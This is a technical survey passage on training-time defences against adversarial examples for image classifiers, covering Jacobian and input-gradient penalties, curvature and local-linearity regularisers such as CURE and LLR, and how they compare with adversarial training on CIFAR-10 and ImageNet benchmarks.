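Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio made one of the first attempts at such a defence in 2014. They borrowed their penalty from the contractive autoencoder, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) of its encoder's Jacobian, and applied it to the Jacobian of each layer with respect to the layer before. Limiting how much each layer can magnify a perturbation also limits the whole network, but only loosely, because different layers may magnify different directions. For example, if one layer has the Jacobian diag(3, 1) and the next has diag(1, 3), each can triple the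 length of a signal. Together they also only triple it, but multiplying their maximum factors gives a bound of nine.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Their networks resisted adversarial examples that transferred from other models. People also rated the mistakes that attacks caused in these networks as more legitimate. Transferred examples help detect gradient masking, but they are weaker than a direct attack, so they give an optimistic estimate of robustness.

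Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Frobenius norm of the full Jacobian at the training images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they found that this generally protected better than adversarial training, and that combining the two worked better still. The Jacobian penalty also beat the input-gradient penalty under two of the three attacks they used. However, the comparison with adversarial training is weak evidence, because the attacks were FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, none of which is a strong many-step attack with a fixed budget.

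A network can reduce either penalty without moving its decision boundary. The input gradient equals Jᵀ(p − e_y), so it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Greater confidence doesn't shrink J, but dividing all the logits by 100 does. The cross-entropy discourages this scaling, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards equality and the loss on ten classes towards ln 10, or 2.3. The distance to the boundary depends on the ratio of the gap between logits to the size of that gap's gradient, and neither penalty controls this ratio directly.

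### Estimating the Jacobian's size from one projection

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid the need for one backward pass per class by estimating the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm from random projections. They draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the C logits, and use

‖J‖_F² = C · E[ ‖vᵀJ‖² ].

The vector vᵀJ is the input gradient of the single number v·z, so it takes one backward pass.

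Suppose J = diag(3, 1), with two classes and two inputs. The estimate is 2 × 9 = 18 if v points along the first axis and 2 × 1 = 2 if v points along the second. At an angle φ to the first axis, the estimate is 2(9cos²φ + sin²φ). Since cos²φ and sin²φ each average ½ over all directions, the mean is 9 + 1 = 10, which is the squared Frobenius norm. The factor C, which is 2 here, is missing from one of the paper's equations but present in its algorithm.

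A single estimate can be far off, as this example shows, but the errors partly cancel across a batch. With n projections per image and a batch of B images, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nB). On MNIST with batches of 100, training with one projection gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty. It took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

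The penalty reduced the Jacobian's Frobenius norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. ℓ2 weight decay reduced the norm to 4.6. Hoffman and colleagues report large gains in robustness to random and adversarial changes. But in a later comparison on CIFAR-100, the same penalty raised accuracy under a weak two-step PGD attack only from 11.7% to 13.3%.

### Finite differences

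Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by measuring the slope with a short step. They compute the input gradient, scale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and then treat d as fixed:

‖∇_x L(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )², with h = 0.01.

Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to the weights takes only ordinary backpropagation. For the ℓ1 norm, which matches an ℓ∞ attacker, d is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of inputs. Each CIFAR-10 pixel value then moves by about 0.05 gray levels, so the method resembles FGSM training with a very small step. The measured slope also reflects some of the curvature along the step, so the penalty discourages curvature too.

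They trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with the squared ℓ1 penalty and attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two others, one of which needs no gradients. They kept the best result for each image. The table shows accuracy, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Unaltered images | 2 gray levels | 8 gray levels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
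| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| PGD, budget of 2 gray levels | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| PGD, budget of 8 gray levels | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

This was a strong evaluation for 2019. The gradient penalty nearly matched adversarial training at 2 gray levels, as expected from the first-order argument, and fell further behind at 8. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 percentage points, but the best adversarially trained network was almost 13 points ahead at 8 gray levels. They also report that their strongest ℓ2 penalty beat adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. That comparison favours the penalty, because they had trained the competing networks against ℓ∞ attacks.

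On ImageNet, the penalty increased training time from 20 to 34 hours. With perturbations of 2 gray levels, the correct class was among the network's top five choices for 47% of attacked images, up from 10%. At 8 gray levels, the figure fell to 4%. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

### The operator norm

An attacker needs only one harmful direction, whereas the Frobenius norm adds up the network's sensitivity in all of them. The corresponding measure for a single worst direction is the operator norm,

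‖J‖_(p,q) = max ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1.

If the logits are linear within the budget ε, an ℓp attacker can change them by at most ε‖J‖_(p,q) in the ℓq norm. For p = q = 2, ‖J‖_(p,q) is the largest singular value of J. For J = diag(3, 1) this is 3, slightly less than the Frobenius norm of √10 ≈ 3.16. For an ℓ∞ attacker and the ℓ1 norm of the logit change, ‖J‖_(p,q) is 4, because the attacker can change both inputs at once.

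Roth and colleagues proved that adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to penalising this norm at each training image, under two conditions. The attack must maximise the ℓq distance between the logits of the original and altered images, instead of the cross-entropy, and the altered image must stay in the same activation region as the original. The second condition is very restrictive, and judging by Sotoudeh and Thakur's counts of activation regions, an attack of 8 gray levels goes far beyond the range in which the equivalence is exact.

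The theorem is still useful for comparing defences. Older methods limit the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which bounds the network's sensitivity everywhere, including far from any real image. A good classifier should be nearly constant within each class but change sharply between classes, and a global limit mainly suppresses those sharp changes. Penalising the Jacobian at the data avoids this. In experiments, both adversarial training and a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value made networks much more linear around the data than ordinary training. The penalty saves no time, though, because computing that value takes as much work as PGD training.

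### Smooth activations and ImageNet

Until 2024, gradient penalties had not come close to adversarial training on ImageNet. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* largely closed the gap with a simple training loss:

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ)‖∇_x L(x)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of the pixel values. The network was a Swin-B transformer that had already undergone ordinary training. It then trained for another 100 epochs without seeing a single adversarial example. The comparison network started from the same weights and trained on three-step PGD examples. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

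| Training | Unaltered images | 1 gray level | 2 gray levels | 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the standard ImageNet budget, the gradient penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 gray levels, a small ResNet trained with the penalty reached 39.60% robust accuracy and 77.74% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% for adversarial training.

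The evaluation is convincing. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks lowered it by 0.08. Accuracy under a hundred-step PGD attack was 54% with the network's own gradient and 63.59% with the adversarially trained network's gradient. If the network's gradients were masked, its own gradient would normally give the weaker attack.

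Swin transformers use the GELU, a smooth activation function. To test whether smoothness matters, the same study replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs or SiLUs, which are also smooth, and briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy. It then trained each version for the same 50 epochs, with either the gradient penalty or PGD examples.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: unaltered | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: unaltered | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
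|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty, but only 1 point with adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network also lost accuracy on unaltered images, so training itself had failed. If the network had merely had small gradients at the data points and steep slopes beyond nearby kinks, it would have stayed accurate on those images. The failure is consistent with double backpropagation ignoring how ReLU units switch on and off, which gives the optimiser a misleading gradient of the penalty.

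Gradient penalties may still be useful for ReLU networks. All three networks in the experiment used the same penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have suited the ReLU network better. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks became fairly robust on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a finite step can cross kinks and so include their effect in the penalty. Even with smooth activations, accuracy could crash unless training used an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, which may also help explain the disappointing results of earlier studies.

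The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. The gradient tends to be larger in flat parts of the image than at edges in ordinary networks, and larger at edges in robust ones. A Swin-B network trained to align the gradients of its class outputs with image edges, without any penalty on their size, reached 35.02% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4 gray levels, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved.

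### Penalties proposed in 2025 and 2026

Several later papers change the norm, the layer or the way of finding sensitive directions. Their evaluations vary widely in strength.

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian J, which is the length of its longest row. They arrange J with one row per input value, so the penalty applies to the input value that most influences the logits. Their algorithm estimates all the squared row lengths at once, since these are the diagonal entries of JJᵀ. It multiplies JJᵀ by a vector X of random signs, multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of X, and averages over many such vectors. It then computes the exact length of the row with the largest estimate.

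On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 11.7% to 14.5%, and on Tiny-ImageNet from 20.2% to 23.4%. Penalties on the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value helped less. But PGD ran for only two steps, the only other attack was FGSM, and the comparison did not include adversarial training. The penalized norm also doesn't match these attacks, because to first order it limits the effect of ℓ1 perturbations, while FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack.

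Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returns to penalising each layer separately. If unit i of a layer has input z_i, incoming weights W_i and activation function φ, the layer's penalty is

Σ_i φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖₂².

This is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's own Jacobian, so the idea is close to Gu and Rigazio's. It requires no input gradient. In 960 training runs on small, fully connected networks, DREG averaged 76.70% accuracy, compared with 76.27% without a penalty. The tests covered clean and randomly corrupted data but no adversarial attacks, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial changes.

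*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) controls the gradient's direction instead of its size. It adds a penalty that is lower when the cosine between the gradient and the input is high, and does the same for the features of the first few layers. If the gradient is parallel to the image, changes at right angles to the image have no first-order effect. The attacker can still move along the gradient, but this mostly makes the image brighter or darker, which Lin et al. expect to be harmless. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that all the models classified correctly before the attack.

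| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| APGD, targeted | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

The AutoAttack results can't be right if the budget was the same throughout. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than under targeted APGD alone. An undefended network also kept 86.3% accuracy, which suggests that the attack was not working properly. Under targeted APGD, DeepDefense was less robust than PGD training. The Square Attack also lowered its accuracy more than PGD did, which is a sign of gradient masking. The alignment is also weaker on new images. In the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on training images and 0.54 on test images.

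Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid differentiating with respect to the input altogether. They start from the fact that, for a given vector z of inputs to a layer's units, a ReLU layer subtracts one component from it:

ReLU(z) = z − v(v·z),

where v has length 1 and points along the negative part of z. For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1), and subtracting the component (0, −4) leaves (3, 0). For each layer, they take the difference ReLU(z) − z and pass it through the remaining layers with the activations removed. This gives one vector of changes to the logits per layer. The training penalty is high if adding a random multiple of any of these vectors to the network's logits would change the predicted class.

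A related calculation, run backwards through the weights, gives seven directions in the input space of Johnson and Rim's MNIST network. Much of the effect of attacks depends on these directions. AutoAttack fooled the network on 28.0% of images, but on only 9.2% after Johnson and Rim removed the part of each change that lay along the seven directions. When they removed the part along seven random directions instead, the attack still fooled the network on 25.4%.

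They tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, expressing the ℓ2 budget as a share of the image's length.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At perturbation budgets above 0.02, Johnson and Rim's method gives real protection, though less than PGD training, and each epoch takes about as long as an epoch of PGD training with 2.8 steps. They emphasise that the method matches PGD training at budgets up to 0.02, but those results are less informative because even the undefended network is almost as accurate there. The attack was strong, but the experiments used only MNIST, and the penalised network was the best of 25 random initialisations on validation data.

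### Why a small derivative can reach beyond the data

A small derivative at an image does not by itself limit the loss a few gray levels away. Suppose the loss along some direction is 50·ReLU(t − 0.001). Its slope at t = 0 is zero, so this direction adds nothing to a gradient penalty. But the slope jumps to 50 about a quarter of a gray level from the image, and at 4 gray levels the loss has risen by 0.73.

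A smooth activation makes the slope harder to hide from the penalty. If softplus(1000u)/1000 replaces ReLU(u) in the example, the slope at t = 0 becomes 13.4, and the penalty can act on it. This is only a partial safeguard, because a sharper bend would hide the slope again. With softplus(10,000u)/10,000, the slope at t = 0 is only about 0.002.

Finlay and Oberman state what else a guarantee requires. Let m(x) be the correct class's output minus the largest other output. No change of size ε can fool the network if

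m(x) > ε‖∇m(x)‖_* + ω(ε),

where ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear prediction within the budget. With a margin of 0.5, a gradient norm of 10 and a budget of 0.02, the image is safe if ω is below 0.3. A gradient penalty reduces only the first term on the right directly, and ω is very hard to compute. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling. For their CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8 gray levels, but their attacks reached 58.7%. The estimated ω was therefore probably too small for some images, and they acknowledge that their bound sometimes fails.

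In practice, penalising the gradient at the data points can also smooth the loss around them. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* measures this in the three Swin-B networks. The linearity error in the table is the squared interpolation error that ELLE penalises, measured within 4 gray levels of the image.

| Training | Average norm of the Hessian | Linearity error |
|---|---|---|
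| Ordinary | about 1,000,000 | 0.0036 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.79 | 0.000019 |
| Adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.000008 |

The gradient penalty reduced curvature at the images about a million-fold, although the training loss didn't penalize curvature directly. This answers the objection empirically for this network, but the measured curvature is still too high for a useful guarantee. The ratio of curvature to gradient length averaged 2.15, so the gradient could double within a distance of about 0.47 in the most curved direction. That distance is at most 0.3 gray levels when spread evenly over an ImageNet image, less than a tenth of the budget. The adversarially trained network has almost the same ratio, so its robustness at 4 gray levels doesn't follow from its derivatives at the image either.

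The objection does help explain why the gradient penalty falls behind as the budget grows. Adversarial training led by 0.4 points at a budget of 1 gray level, 1.2 at 2 and 4.5 at 4. It lowers the loss at points farther from the original images, while the penalty acts only at the images themselves. This is consistent with the penalised network's higher curvature a short distance from the images.

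## Defences that reduce curvature

The function 50t² has a slope of zero at t = 0, so a gradient penalty at that point would not change it. The line 3t has a slope of 3 everywhere. At t = 0.01 the curve is lower than the line (0.005 compared with 0.03), but by t = 0.3 it is much higher (4.5 compared with 0.9). A robust loss needs a slope that is small at the image and stays small across the whole perturbation budget. Straightness alone doesn't ensure this, since a straight line such as 100t has a large slope everywhere.

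The size of the Hessian is a poor measure of straightness because it depends on the function's scale. Dividing 50t² by 1,000, for example, cuts its second derivative from 100 to 0.1 without changing its shape. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient, which gives a normalised curvature that stays the same when the function is multiplied by a constant.

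### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss. They trained a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples, and estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 test images. The ordinary network had very high curvature in a few directions, and the extra training greatly reduced it. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 4 gray levels.

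| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After training on DeepFool examples | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

An attack that computed the gradient twenty times did far more damage to the ordinary network than one that computed it once, but only slightly more to the robust network. We would expect this if the robust network's gradient hardly changes along the attack's path.

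To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they penalised curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds this term to the loss:

λ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The term measures how much the gradient changes over a step of length h. CURE checks only one direction per image because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high. In the ordinary network, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

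The step length was h = 1.5. The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, which would make the step only 0.03 gray levels per value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step would be about 7 gray levels per value, which fits better with the stated aim of measuring curvature over more than an infinitesimal distance.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 gray levels.

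| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE needs only 20 epochs of further training, and its penalty takes two backward passes per batch, compared with about ten for a strong attack. Gradient masking explains little of the result, since a gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, leaving the WideResNet with 44.5% accuracy. RobustBench later listed CURE's accuracy under AutoAttack as 38.50%.

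The theory behind CURE treats the loss as quadratic near the image. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the label, the gradient has length g, and the largest curvature is ν. The smallest change that fools the network then has a Euclidean length of at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = 1 and c = 1, this is 0.25 for ν = 24 and 0.5 for ν = 4, and it approaches 1 as ν approaches zero. Lower curvature therefore helps if the slope stays the same, but the training experiment did not hold the slope fixed. Halving every variation in a network's loss would cut the CURE penalty to a quarter without making the loss any straighter.

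### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear prediction over the whole budget. They define the worst error as

γ(x) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

Adding and subtracting the linear prediction gives a bound on the loss after any allowed change:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(x).

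Suppose the loss at the image is 0.1, the linear term is at most 0.3 and γ is 0.2. The loss then can't exceed 0.6, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least about 55% and the label can't change. As with Finlay and Oberman's bound, this is not a guarantee in practice, because a search for γ can underestimate it.

The method, LLR, searches for γ much as PGD searches for a high loss. It starts from a random δ, takes gradient steps that increase the prediction error, and projects δ back into the budget after each step. Training then penalises both the prediction error and |δ·∇L(x)| at the resulting δ. This δ may not be the steepest direction, so the second penalty doesn't directly control the largest possible linear term, ε‖∇L(x)‖₁.

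Qin and colleagues compared LLR with CURE, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table use the softplus activation. Perturbations are limited to 8 gray levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: attacked | ImageNet: unaltered | ImageNet: attacked |
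|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 49.79% | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% | – | – |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% | 72.70% | 47.00% |

AutoAttack later measured LLR's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 52.84%, close to the original figure. The ImageNet test was weaker because it used 1,000 images and an attack that did not try each wrong class in turn. LLR's lead on ImageNet is probably still real, since on CIFAR-10 this kind of attack overestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness by 5.5 points and LLR's by only 2.1. LLR had no lead on ImageNet for perturbations of up to 16 gray levels. Both methods kept about 6% accuracy there, and LLR's accuracy on unaltered images was 13 points lower.

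Training on ImageNet took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, on the same 128 processor cores. Most of the saving comes from using 2 attack steps per batch instead of 30. Adversarial training may not need 30, however. On CIFAR-10, it reached 45.9% robust accuracy with 4 steps and 46.1% with 16. The advantage of LLR is clearer at 2 steps, where adversarial training fell to 0% and LLR, even without its slope term, reached 44.5%.

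### Larger activation regions

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each activation region, so a defender can also try to push the edges of the region away from each training image. If the region's linear formula continued to hold, a unit's input q would reach zero at a distance of |q|/‖∇q‖₂ from the image. For example, a unit with q = 0.2 and a gradient of length 4 would switch off at a distance of 0.05. The smallest such distance over all units, d_B, is the distance from the image to the edge of the region.

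Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, combine d_B with d_D, DeepFool's distance to the decision boundary, which is predicted from the region's linear formula. If d_D is smaller than d_B, d_D is exactly the length of the smallest change that alters the label. If d_B is smaller, no change shorter than d_B can alter the label. For example, when d_D = 0.4, a d_B of 0.1 guarantees only that no change shorter than 0.1 alters the label, while a d_B of 0.5 proves that the smallest such change has length 0.4. Their training penalty raises both distances until they reach chosen targets.

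For a network with one hidden layer trained on German traffic signs, Croce and colleagues could compute the exact length of the shortest adversarial perturbation for more than 99% of test images, compared with about 1% after ordinary training. They used these lengths to check the Carlini–Wagner attack and found that its perturbations were at least 10% longer than necessary for 18.5% of the images. For convolutional networks, the linear regions remained so small that exact lengths were available for at most 0.1% of images.

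The larger regions also help other certification methods, which work best when few units can switch within the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2 gray levels, these methods certified 11.5% of test images for an adversarially trained network and 45.8% for one also trained with the region penalty. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 73% to 65% with the penalty.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, enlarge the linear regions for a different purpose, to make gradients reliable as explanations of a network's decisions. Their method certifies that the gradient stays the same within some distance of an input, but not that the predicted class does. On MNIST, it raised the median certified Euclidean distance from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. In the network with the 0.0297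 median, some 1s and 7s lay in the same region, where the network is exactly linear. The benefit was much smaller on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, where the largest gradient change that Lee and colleagues found near a typical image fell by only 6%.

### Why linearity can be both the cause and the cure

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour, yet CURE and LLR make networks harder to fool by making the loss more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced CURE, called this somewhat surprising. But in the linear explanation, the attack increases the loss by ε‖∇L‖₁, which depends on how steep the loss is, so a linear loss with small derivatives increases only a little.

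The explanation and the defences also concern different functions. Goodfellow and colleagues described the logits as nearly linear, while CURE and LLR make the loss more linear. The softmax makes the loss curved even if the logits are exactly linear. Consider two linear classifiers with two classes, one steeper than the other. Each has a score of s = 5 in favour of the correct class and a loss of softplus(−s). An attack lowers the score by 10 in the steeper classifier and by 1 in the other.

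| Classifier | Score after attack | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | −5 | 0.067 | 5.000 | 4.933 |
| Gentle | 4 | 0.0067 | 0.0114 | 0.0047 |

Both scores are perfectly straight, but the prediction error that LLR penalises is about a thousand times larger for the steep classifier. Straightening the loss therefore forces the logits to become less steep. Qin and colleagues prove a general version for the cross-entropy:

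|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √( 2(γ + e) / p_y ),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a particular quadratic approximation to the loss. If e is negligible and p_y is 0.9, a γ of 0.01 limits the linear term to 0.15.

One real disagreement remains. Goodfellow and colleagues expected more nonlinear networks to be more robust, and these experiments point the other way.

### Straightness or a smaller slope?

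Both penalties can reduce the slope as well as the curvature, so their success doesn't show which reduction matters. The best direct evidence comes from removing the slope term from LLR, which lowered robust accuracy only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, but from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Penalising deviations from linearity was therefore enough to provide most of the benefit, although by the bound above, this penalty also limits the slope.

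Croce and colleagues ran the opposite comparison, keeping the penalty on the distance to the decision boundary and dropping the one on the size of the linear region. In a ten-layer network for clothing images, the average change they could prove safe shrank from 0.68 to 0.13, while the average change an attack needed fell only from 1.18 to 1.15. Across six networks, neither version was consistently harder to attack, so larger linear regions made robustness much easier to prove without clearly increasing it.

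Adversarial training makes the loss straighter as well as scaling it down. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that it lowers normalised curvature at the image more than a thousandfold, and that a gradient penalty does the same. But Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets left the departure scale of ResNet-50 embeddings almost unchanged. These results are compatible because the first concerns the loss and the second concerns the embedding. A less sensitive network can have a much straighter loss even if its embedding departs from linearity at about the same distance from the image as before.

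It is also hard to design a network that limits curvature without limiting slope. Srinivas and colleagues show that a network's normalised curvature (its curvature relative to its slope) is at most a sum over its layers, in which each layer's curvature is multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. For example, softplus(10x), where a layer of slope 10 comes before the softplus, has ten times the normalised curvature of softplus(x) at the origin. Their low-curvature networks therefore limit the slopes of the layers as well as the curvature of the activation functions. They report better robustness with similar accuracy on unaltered images, but we can't tell from these results how much low curvature contributes on its own.

 

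Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained CIFAR networks with adjustable activation functions and found that robust accuracy peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Robust accuracy fell on either side of that range, so a smoother activation function is not always better; the ordinary softplus, at 0.25, is far below the range. They ran each setting only once, and they attribute the pattern to curvature with respect to the weights, whereas CURE and LLR reduce curvature with respect to the input. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that smoother activations largely prevent robust accuracy on new images from declining late in training.

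### Standing against adversarial training today

Adversarially trained networks lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by a wide margin. The table shows selected entries from RobustBench, tested with perturbations of up to 8 gray levels and the strongest known attack on each network.

| Rank | Method | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
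| 67 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 69 | LLR | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 80 | GradAlign | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| 87 | CURE | 83.11% | 38.50% |

The network with 75.28% under AutoAttack ranks second, because an attack adapted to its design lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

The 21-point gap between LLR and the leader isn't due only to the training method, because the leader is a much larger network trained on far more data. LLR roughly matched TRADES, a method from the same period. The leaderboard has no LLR network trained at the leader's scale, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap would remain at equal scale.

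Linearity penalties have been more successful at making one-step training reliable. In tests by Li and Yu, the stronger version of SEAT reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.4% for seven-step PGD training and 46.4% for TRADES. Training took about 45 minutes, compared with 9 hours for PGD training and 22 for TRADES, partly because SEAT ran for 30 epochs instead of 100.

Newer one-step methods can work without such a penalty. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with a step suited to another ℓp norm. This method reaches 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and takes 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. The best one-step method in the same benchmark reaches 50.10%. With the sign step, the same training recipe collapsed in one of three runs and averaged 49.34% in the other two.

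*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that training with an explicit curvature penalty still takes about four times as long as ordinary training. To stabilise attributions, which score how much each pixel contributed to a decision, the paper recommends lowering curvature indirectly, through training settings or smoother activation functions.
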